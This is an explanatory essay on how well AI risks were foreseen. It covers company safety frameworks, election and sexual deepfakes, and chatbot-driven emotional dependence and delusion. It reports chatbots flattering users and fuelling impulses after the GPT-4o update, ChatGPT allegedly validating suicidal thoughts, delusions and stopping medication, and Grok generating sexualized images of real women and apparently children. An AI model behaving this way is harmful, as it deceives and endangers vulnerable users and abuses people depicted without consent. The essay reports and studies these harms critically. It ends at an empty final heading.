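Companies could make up for gaps in published research by searching for new dangers in their own models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve had done so when the non-profit SaferAI assessed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the company did not mention a criterion, and 10% means it barely did.

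| Company | Overall | Covering known risks | Searching for unknown risks before release | Watching for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 38% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 63% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 43% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 0% | 5% |
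| NVIDIA | 16% | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 25% |

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for searching for unknown risks before release, and the other three scored only slightly higher. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which people probe a model for flaws, might reveal new risks. NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve describes a process designed to discover new kinds of risk.

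Meta stands out for its plan to look for new threats after release, through regular exercises and workshops with experts. It says it would design tests for any threats they find. But Stelling and colleagues note that this process starts only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so Meta might miss harm from less capable models.

Most companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, typically weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for adding another. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria would probably exclude slow social harms such as loneliness or the loss of entry-level jobs.

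Cohere left the danger of AI systems acting on their own out of its safety framework because it thought the studies were immature and the theories about how harm would occur were unclear. There are usually few good studies of a new danger, so a company that waits for them will tend to recognize the danger late.

Companies may do more than their frameworks promise. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so Anthropic got no credit for a 2022 paper in which its researchers described searching a model for unforeseen problems. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had scored. The scores involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. However, readers can check the published reasons for each score.

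Still, the zeros are informative, because companies can commit to looking for new categories of risk. An early version of OpenAI's framework provided for a team to do this and said that the existing categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the later version. Large developers have a reason to promise less, because under a Californian law they can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks.

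### What the EU's code of practice requires

The European Union requires some AI companies to look for risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code's safety section applies to the most capable models, which pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public or society.

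The code names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also look for others, as follows:

1. The company lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider what it knows about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses.
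2. It analyses the nature and sources of these risks.
3. It decides which of them are systemic, and assesses those along with the four named ones.

This duty is much broader than any that the twelve companies accepted in their frameworks. For instance, a developer that learned of users becoming delusional would have to consider whether this was a systemic risk to public health, even though delusion is not one of the four named risks.

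But the company decides the third step, so it can list a harm and then conclude that the harm isn't systemic. The search also relies heavily on existing evidence, such as incident reports. That should help companies catch harms that have begun to appear, but it will help less with harms that have never happened.

### Why a thin topic may not be a neglected one

Counting papers is a crude way to find neglected dangers. Strauss and colleagues found only five papers on copyright, but they also mention nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers. Judges and lawyers may be the right people to decide what developers owe authors, and a shortage of papers from computer scientists does not mean society is ignoring the question. Similarly, economists study job loss and psychologists study dependence, often at institutions outside the sample.

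Other topics get little research because nobody knows how to make progress on them. Delaney and colleagues found only two papers on systems that are safe by design. Proving how a large AI model will behave would be extremely useful but is extremely difficult, so talented researchers may reasonably work on something else. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies' plans against loss of control, which received a median score of 6%, are weak for a similar reason.

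Researchers may also keep their work secret. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company might not want to tell attackers how its defences work, or give competitors a technique that makes models more useful as well as safer. Strauss and colleagues cite a report that Google DeepMind has been holding back research for competitive reasons. Unpublished work may still protect a company's own customers, but other companies can't copy it and outsiders can't check it.

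Finally, a topic may get little attention because it deserves little. People can easily invent new categories of AI risk, and most of these would have no papers. A lack of papers is a reason for concern only if there is independent evidence that the harm is serious, that research could help, and that nobody else is dealing with it.

Addictive chatbots meet this standard better than copyright does. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits over teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with chatbots and allegedly harmed themselves. Researchers could study the problem if companies gave them access to records of how people use the products.

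### How companies' interests steer research

Strauss and colleagues think companies' incentives help explain the gaps. They argue that companies have the best information about harm from their products but also the strongest reasons not to publish it. For example, if a company documented how its chatbot affected lonely teenagers, those teenagers' lawyers could use the findings against it in court.

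The paper's table contains evidence that commercial interests matter. Universities published about 2.3 papers on generative AI for every company paper, but the ratio was nearly seven to one on misinformation and six to one on medicine. On accuracy, companies published almost as many papers as universities, 24 compared with 28. Customers complain when a model invents facts, so studying that problem helps a company make its product more attractive. The company gains much less from studying how strangers might use the product to mislead voters.

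The popularity of human feedback fits the same pattern. Delaney and colleagues say that researchers first developed its main technique to improve safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. They think a company has more reason to study a safety problem if the results would make its products more useful, improve its reputation or help it comply with the law. A company has none of these incentives to study a harm that falls on people who aren't its customers and that no law covers.

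Academics also have incentives that affect what they study. According to Delaney and colleagues, interpretability suits universities because researchers can work on smaller models and publish the results. Problems that appear only in the largest models, or only after years of use, are poor topics for doctoral students who need to finish a thesis. Benchmarks have a related bias. Strauss and colleagues point out that somebody has to label every test item in advance, so researchers can measure only failures they already know how to recognize.

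Strauss and colleagues also blame the influence of people who worry about existential risk, which they think leads researchers to treat the model itself as the danger and overlook how companies sell it. This explanation is less convincing than the commercial one. Only 3 of the 80 papers in the earlier count were about AI systems that seek power, and none were about controlling hostile ones. One would expect more of both if fear of extinction determined what companies studied. Companies mostly published safety research that also improves products.

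None of these counts directly measures funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open how much funding from companies, charities and governments shapes the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. The claim that funders steer attention away from certain harms is plausible but largely untested.

### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI safety, thinks researchers should pay less attention to how serious a problem looks and more to whether company leaders and policymakers can recognize and understand it. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, he calls a problem legible if they can, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. He accepts that most problems fall between the two.

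His argument has a surprising conclusion:

1. Leaders are unlikely to release a powerful AI system while they can see that a serious problem with it remains unsolved.
2. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason for delay, and the system comes out sooner.
3. Illegible problems don't delay the release, so researchers now have less time to solve them.
4. From the standpoint of existential risk, work on legible problems may therefore do little good or even do harm. It would be better to work on illegible problems, or to make them legible.

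Dai has long worried that AI systems could unintentionally corrupt people's values. This would be harder to notice than a chatbot helping a tester design a weapon, which an executive can see by reading the transcript. If millions of people discussed moral questions with chatbots and gradually adopted worse opinions, they would believe they had learned something, and the executive, who has been using a chatbot too, might agree. No test would show a failure unless somebody had worked out in advance how to recognize a change for the worse.

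Counting papers does little to reveal problems that nobody has described clearly. Researchers have to choose categories or search words before they count, so such a problem won't appear even as a category with zero papers. A company that assesses a fixed list of risks will miss these problems for the same reason.

The first step in Dai's argument is the weakest, because leaders often go ahead despite problems they can see. Strauss and colleagues say companies have acknowledged in their own documents that models can be dangerously persuasive, but have not introduced safeguards to match. OpenAI's framework lets its leadership accept whatever risk remains, and in 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. If a company would release a system anyway, solving a legible problem makes the system less dangerous without bringing the release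 forward.

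## Deepfakes: election deception and sexual abuse

Deepfakes are a legible problem by Dai's definition, because anyone can understand what might go wrong when AI produces convincing images, video or audio of real people doing things they never did. Some people use deepfakes to deceive voters, and others make sexual deepfakes of people, nearly always women, without their consent. Most public forecasts before the 2024 elections were about deceiving voters, although almost all the deepfakes counted online by then were pornographic.

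### What people predicted for 2024

*The Global Risks Report 2024* (World Economic Forum, 2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. The ranking came from a September 2023 survey in which nearly 1,500 people, about half of them in business, rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 7.

The Forum defined misinformation as false information of any kind that spreads widely and makes people distrust facts and authority, so respondents may not have been thinking of AI. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" only 29th. But when the Forum asked which risks were most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, 53% chose AI-generated misinformation, behind only extreme weather. The Forum's own summary, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), also linked misinformation's top ranking to deepfake videos and voice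 cloning.

The Forum predicted that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" within two years. Because AI tools no longer required special skills, it expected many more people to produce fakes. Social media companies would struggle to stop overlapping campaigns aimed at particular groups of voters. People might then doubt that newly elected governments were legitimate, which could lead to unrest, terrorism and, in extreme cases, the collapse of a state.

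The AI researchers who ranked false information first among the scenarios in AI Impacts' 2023 survey made a much vaguer prediction. The question covered 30 years and did not separate how likely the harm was from how bad it would be, so nothing that happened in 2024 could have proved them wrong.

The American public was more specific, with 78% of adults expecting abuses of AI to affect the outcome of the 2024 presidential election, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (2024). However, the Center also described the same 78% as expecting people to use AI to manipulate social media, create fake information and discourage voting, all of which can happen without changing who wins.

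Some specialists were less worried. Narayanan and Kapoor, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, had argued that AI makes lies easier to produce but not to distribute, and that the difficulty of distribution limits influence campaigns. Before Britain voted in July 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed.

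### What researchers counted afterwards

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan checked their prediction against WIRED magazine's database of AI uses in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In one of these, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts at political deception.

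They also estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or voice actor. Ordinary editing, such as slowing down a speech to make Kamala Harris sound as if she were slurring her words, was also far more common than AI. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-made items in the misinformation it documented about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

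Researchers at the Turing Institute found 16 viral fakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to Europarabct. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that they concluded these had no meaningful effect on the results. The researchers found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" in the US campaign, as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

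In evidence to Parliament, The Alan Turing Institute gave two main reasons for the limited effect. Misleading AI content was scarce compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message. The deepfakes hardened partisan divisions but did little to win over undecided voters.

In January, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received the year's best-known fake, a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Carr and Köhler, writing for the Munich Security Conference, point out that people quickly exposed it. The US communications regulator fined the man responsible $6 million.

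Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, says in Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) that any effect was "modest and limited in scope".

### What the counts could miss

All these studies found less than the forecasts suggested, but they don't agree on how many deepfakes there were. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites an international panel that found 215 cases of deceptive election deepfakes across all 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, gathered 231 deepfakes from social media around the US election alone. Their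 collection was broader, but the international count is obviously incomplete, since researchers found so many more deepfakes in one country by looking harder. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their database may also be missing many entries.

Someone has to see a fake and recognize it before it can enter a database. Researchers are therefore more likely to miss fakes that are convincing or sent in private messages. Meta's figure also covers only Meta's platforms. In Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation*, Meta says that fake videos linked to Russian influence operations appeared on X and Telegram.

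Counting fakes also can't measure the damage when a politician dismisses a genuine recording as AI-made. The Forum had foreseen this danger, writing that merely questioning whether something was fabricated might be enough.

None of the studies measured how many votes the fakes changed. They found few deceptive deepfakes and no sign of a changed result. This is strong evidence that deepfakes did not radically disrupt elections, but weaker evidence that they did not affect any close contest.

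### Elections in 2025 and 2026

The Forum's two-year period ran until the beginning of 2026, so it also covers the more than 100 national elections scheduled for 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) described more sophisticated fakes, scams that used politicians' faces, attempts to keep people from voting, and chatbots that repeated planted falsehoods.

American campaigns used AI on a much larger scale in the November 2026 midterms. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads, with about $20 million spent on them. By 4 September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). After the election, estimated spending was at least $187 million. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, put the figure for the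 whole 2024 cycle at $50,000 in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

These sums are what sponsors paid for ads that used AI, even slightly, so they don't measure spending on deception. The project found ads by searching for disclaimers, following news reports and watching for AI visuals, so it certainly missed some. No federal law required a disclaimer, and 69% of the ads the project had found by September carried none.

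Political strategists told NPR that AI-generated political ads had not swayed voters, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Many of the ads were absurd. One showed Michigan's Democratic Senate candidate hiding in a Trojan horse with Bernie Sanders. A Texas programmer remembered thinking the AI ads he saw were clearly fake, but couldn't remember anything else about them.

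The strategists' judgement is only informed opinion, and election results don't show what effect the deepfakes had. More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost, but they might have lost by more without the ads. In Texas, supporters of Ken Paxton used a deepfake to show his Republican rival dancing with a Democrat. Paxton won that primary but lost the general election, after more deepfakes about his new opponent.

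The most visible fakes in the 2026 midterms were paid advertisements from candidates and their supporters. The Forum had instead expected a wide range of actors to overwhelm social media companies with overlapping campaigns that were increasingly hard to trace.

Some covert operations also used text, so a count of deepfakes would not include them. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation. Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots and found that most could not identify AI-made images, even their own.

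It is too early to judge the longer-term forecasts. One Republican strategist told NPR that by 2028 nobody would be able to tell AI ads from real footage. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real. 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, so fakes may damage trust in elections even if they persuade hardly anyone.

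### Sexual deepfakes from 2017 to Grok

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who used AI to put actresses' faces on other women's bodies in pornographic videos, and posted them on Reddit in late 2017.

Deeptrace, a Dutch company that made deepfake-detection software, published the first widely cited count of deepfakes in *The State of Deepfakes* (2019). The company found 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier, and 96% of them were nonconsensual pornography. On the pornographic sites it examined, all the people deepfaked were women.

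By 2023 the number had grown to 95,820, 98% of them pornographic, according to the website Home Security Heroes. Both organizations had a commercial interest in making deepfakes sound alarming, and neither could see what people shared privately. But both found that pornography far outnumbered everything else.

Early deepfake videos took some skill to make, and most of the victims were famous. In June 2019, an app called DeepNude removed the need for skill by turning an ordinary photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its developer withdrew it within days, after journalists wrote about it, but others copied the idea. Anyone who followed the subject in 2019 could see that ordinary women and girls would become victims too.

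Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that the women had posted. Grok often did so, and posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's output that it had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in swimwear and underwear, and doesn't show how many of the images were edits of real people's photographs. Even so, it far exceeds the few hundred election deepfakes that researchers found in all of 2024.

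X restricted the feature to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations.

### Laws against sexual deepfakes

Legislators had started much earlier but moved slowly. In 2019, Virginia extended its law on intimate images to deepfakes, and California gave victims a right to sue. In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent became a crime in 2024, and creating one did in 2026. The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. It makes publishing such images a federal crime and, since May 2026, has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

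The EU's 2024 AI Act dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring people to disclose that the content was artificial. A label can help voters avoid being fooled by a fake speech, but it does little for a woman whose colleagues are looking at a fake nude of her. The EU has since amended the act to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Because the act regulates AI systems, the ban can apply to companies that supply the tools as well as the people who use them.

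### The four questions

| Question | Election deception | Sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Was the harm named in advance? | Yes, many times | Yes, before the tools became easy to use, though after the first cases |
| Was its mechanism right? | Partly. Fakes became easy to make, but this did not make them persuasive or help them reach undecided voters | Yes. The 2019 app worked in essentially the same way as Grok did in 2026 |
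| Were its scale, victims and timing right? | No for 2024 and 2025. Later elections are still open | Mostly. Researchers knew the victims were women and the numbers were growing fast, but nobody seems to have forecast millions of images in days |
| Did anyone act on the warning? | Yes, quickly. Companies, regulators and about 30 US states did | Yes, but most national laws came five years or more after the 2019 count |

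The Forum's 2024 report also mentions sexual deepfakes, but only in a single clause, which predicted that "new classes of crimes" would proliferate, "such as non-consensual deepfake pornography". This crime was at least six years old by then. The report contains far more about elections.

### Why the two forecasts turned out so differently

AI helps sexual abusers much more than it helps propagandists. A political campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars for a video editor, so free software saves it little. A teenage boy who wants to humiliate a classmate usually couldn't afford one. A propagandist must also reach and persuade a large audience, whereas a sexual image can hurt its victim even if only a few people see it and they all know it's fake.

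This explains why one harm grew faster, but not why forecasters concentrated on the other. They may have done so partly because of who the victims were. Politicians, journalists and executives are directly involved in elections and can put a danger on the agenda, while most women in sexual deepfakes lack that power. The reaction was much faster when the victim was famous. Fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024, and within days X had blocked searches for her name and US senators had introduced a bill.

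But legislators did act to protect the less powerful victims. California passed its laws on sexual and election deepfakes together in 2019. Congress has since passed a law against sexual deepfakes but has not required disclaimers on AI-made political ads. The victims' lack of power therefore explains the delay better than it explains who eventually got legal protection.

The World Economic Forum's question also mattered, because it asked about global crises. An election affects a whole country on a date that everyone knows in advance, while sexual deepfakes harm one person at a time, so they rarely look like a global crisis even when there are millions of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* lists genuine concern, competition for attention and political opportunism among the causes of the alarm about elections, and warns that this alarm can divert attention from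 other harms. That is plausible for newspapers and conferences, which have limited space, but it's hard to show that sexual deepfakes would have received the attention instead.

The warnings about elections may also have helped prevent some of the deception they predicted. Google and OpenAI restricted what their chatbots would say about the US election, Meta introduced new policies, and the fine for the Biden call showed that regulators would punish offenders. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and others made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Without the warnings, more of them might have tried to deceive people.

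Prevention is unlikely to be the main explanation, though. If rules against AI had merely pushed people towards cheap fakes, there would have been fewer deepfakes but not much less deception. Campaigns also used AI heavily in the midterms, mostly without disclosing it, and the strategists still saw little effect on voters. But most of those ads were easy to recognize as fake, perhaps because campaigns feared the consequences of more realistic ones, so how voters would react to large numbers of convincing fakes is still unknown.

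## Chatbots, emotional dependence and delusion

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum noticed that a chatbot can affect people who know they are talking to software. Other researchers warned in 2021 and 2023 that users might rely on chatbots too heavily or develop delusions while talking to them. By autumn 2025, bereaved parents had sued OpenAI, and the company estimated that more than a million people a week showed signs of unusual attachment to ChatGPT.

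### A secretary, a taxonomy and an editorial

Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He wrote in his 1966 paper that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*.

People who knew ELIZA was a program became attached to it too. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* reproduces a passage from Weizenbaum's 1976 book in which he describes his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months. She started a conversation with it and soon asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*,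 he expected all of humanity to suffer from such thinking in the digital age.

Weizenbaum used "delusion" to mean ordinary people's belief that a machine understood them, a milder sense than a psychiatrist's. He was right that people can become attached to a crude program without being fooled by it. But ELIZA mostly repeated people's own words back to them, so he had little reason to foresee software that would praise a user's worst ideas for weeks.

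In 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, Weidinger and colleagues listed the dangers of the technology behind it in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They predicted that users would credit human-like chatbots with empathy, trust them too much and ask them for psychotherapy. In their example, a chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a fully qualified therapist. They also thought companies could use what people confided to build addictive products, and that chatbots tuned like video recommendations might lead people to overuse them and feel worse.

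They were vague about how bad this could get. Their example of psychological harm was disappointment, and their section on how people interact with chatbots did not mention delusions. They came close to the likely mechanism in a passage about stereotypes. It described a "yea-sayer" effect, in which a chatbot agrees with a prejudice the user has brought up, but they did not consider what might happen if the chatbot also agreed with everything else the user said.

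The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard did name delusions, asking in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots could cause them in people prone to psychosis, a condition in which someone loses touch with reality. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), he reasoned that the conversation feels human although the user knows it isn't, and that this conflict might trigger illness in a vulnerable person. Østergaard imagined one patient who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot, and another who thinks he has devised a plan to save the planet.

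There were no verified cases at the time, and Østergaard later described his concern as speculation. Dolan's summary includes the danger that a chatbot would confirm far-fetched ideas. But in *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), Østergaard credits this explanation to a paper he wrote in 2025, so it was probably not central to the original warning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

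The developers had added a new reward to the model's training, based on whether users gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They had also changed how it used memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But it did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Other staff were studying emotional reliance, but their research did not yet influence releases.

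After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which people continued to use until the company removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). One of the best-known deaths in the lawsuits happened in August 2025, more than three months after the withdrawal. If ChatGPT contributed to it, the April update can't be the whole explanation.

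### What the lawsuits allege

That death was a murder-suicide in Connecticut, in which Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that lawyers accuse ChatGPT of encouraging him. In another case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts".

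IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that lawyers filed three more suits on one day in October 2026. One concerns the suicide of a 15-year-old boy, and the other two concern people who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. Later that month, the parents of a 31-year-old woman sued because they believe ChatGPT persuaded her to stop taking her epilepsy medication. Black Enterprise also cites a Reuters report that eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to users.

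These are allegations by people who have a stake in the outcome. Even a complete record of a conversation doesn't show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death and blames his misuse of ChatGPT, including what it calls "unforeseeable use". It is hard to call confiding in a chatbot unforeseeable, since Weidinger and colleagues had predicted four years earlier that users would ask for therapy. It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have foreseen what happened in Raine's particular conversations.

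### More than a million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's users show signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment in a given week. The percentages in this table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
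| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The numbers of people come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. They assume about 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together.

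Even if the estimates are accurate, they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Some people may turn to it because they are already in crisis, and any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal. About 1% of the world's population has psychotic delusions, according to Nautilus' *Delusions Are Often Not So Delusional After All* (2026), which would be about 8 million of those 800 million. OpenAI's figure is much lower, but that doesn't mean chatbots protect people, since many people with delusions never mention them to a chatbot, or don't do so in a particular week.

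The numbers may also be too high. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would flag 400,000 healthy people a week, which is most of the 560,000. OpenAI says it tolerates some false positives to miss fewer real cases.

The figure for attachment is a little different, because attachment to ChatGPT couldn't happen without ChatGPT. But the figure doesn't show whether the chatbot isolated these people or they were already lonely.

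### How a conversation could feed a delusion

Psychiatrists and AI researchers have proposed a mechanism that goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train a model partly on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to like agreement and praise.
2. The model therefore learns to agree with users, even when they are wrong.
3. A user mentions a slightly odd idea. The model supports it, so the user returns with a bolder version, and the model supports that too.
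4. This goes on for weeks. If the chatbot has a memory, it can bring the user's earlier ideas into later conversations, which makes them seem to fit together.
5. The user sleeps less and sees fewer people, so friends and relatives have fewer chances to object.

OpenAI's account of the April update supports the first two steps. The evidence on memory is weaker. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so in general.

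The whole sequence is still a hypothesis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, call their version provisional. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review that proposes a similar "amplification spiral", cites a computer simulation by Dohnány and colleagues in which a chatbot's sycophancy and a user's paranoia reinforced each other. The simulation shows that such a loop is possible under its assumptions, but not that it happens to patients.

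Østergaard thinks chatbots may also worsen mania, a state of extreme elation and energy, by matching the user's mood. To test this, he opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least mildly manic. ChatGPT encouraged him, helped him write a flirtatious message to a waitress he had met at a family dinner, and drafted a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would depend on the positions of the planets. Østergaard admits that this was a single conversation and that he may have led the chatbot toward these responses.

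Other researchers doubt that the danger is new. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that people with delusions have long believed that the radio or television was sending them personal messages. Chatbots may therefore change the content of delusions without changing how many people have them. The commentary does accept one important difference, which is that chatbots reply. A person with delusions can ask a chatbot to confirm them and get an answer.

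### What studies have found so far

Researchers have fairly good evidence that chatbots go along with delusions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an experiment by Yeung and colleagues in which simulated users expressed increasingly delusional scripted thoughts. The chatbots reinforced these thoughts to varying degrees, and did worse when the delusion was only implied. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* reports similar behaviour in a study in JAMA Psychiatry.

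There is much less evidence about what this does to people. The scoping review found seven articles on AI and psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the other was Yeung's experiment.

Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of about 54,000 patients (a figure from The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*) for notes that mentioned chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have been harmful, most often by worsening or entrenching delusions. The search would have missed any patient whose doctor never asked about chatbots or didn't write down the answer. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that these patients would have been healthier without chatbots.

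One Danish patient's case closely resembles what Østergaard had imagined in 2023. A man in his twenties uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He contacted several politicians. ChatGPT's replies encouraged these beliefs, even while he was in hospital.

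The man had no personal or family history of mental illness, so the case suggests that Østergaard may have defined the vulnerable group too narrowly. But he was finishing a thesis while several relatives were seriously ill, and the stress might have been enough to make him manic. He recovered. Other published cases involve clearer risk factors. The patient in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* had taken drugs, and a 26-year-old woman in another case had depression and had been losing sleep.

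Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that he is "quite certain" chatbots can cause delusions, but adds that his opinion is uninteresting until somebody tests it. He wants experiments that measure how volunteers' thoughts and moods change as they talk to a chatbot.

One trial on loneliness and dependence, published by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialize less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

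The factors that the researchers did assign at random had mixed effects. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results couldn't show whether people would have been better off without one.

Chatbots can also help people. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College with 210 adults, a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression by about half on average, a bigger improvement than among people on a waiting list. This is evidence against the idea that any emotional conversation with software is harmful. However, specialists designed the chatbot and staff monitored the conversations, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of confiding in a general-purpose chatbot.

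### How the warnings score

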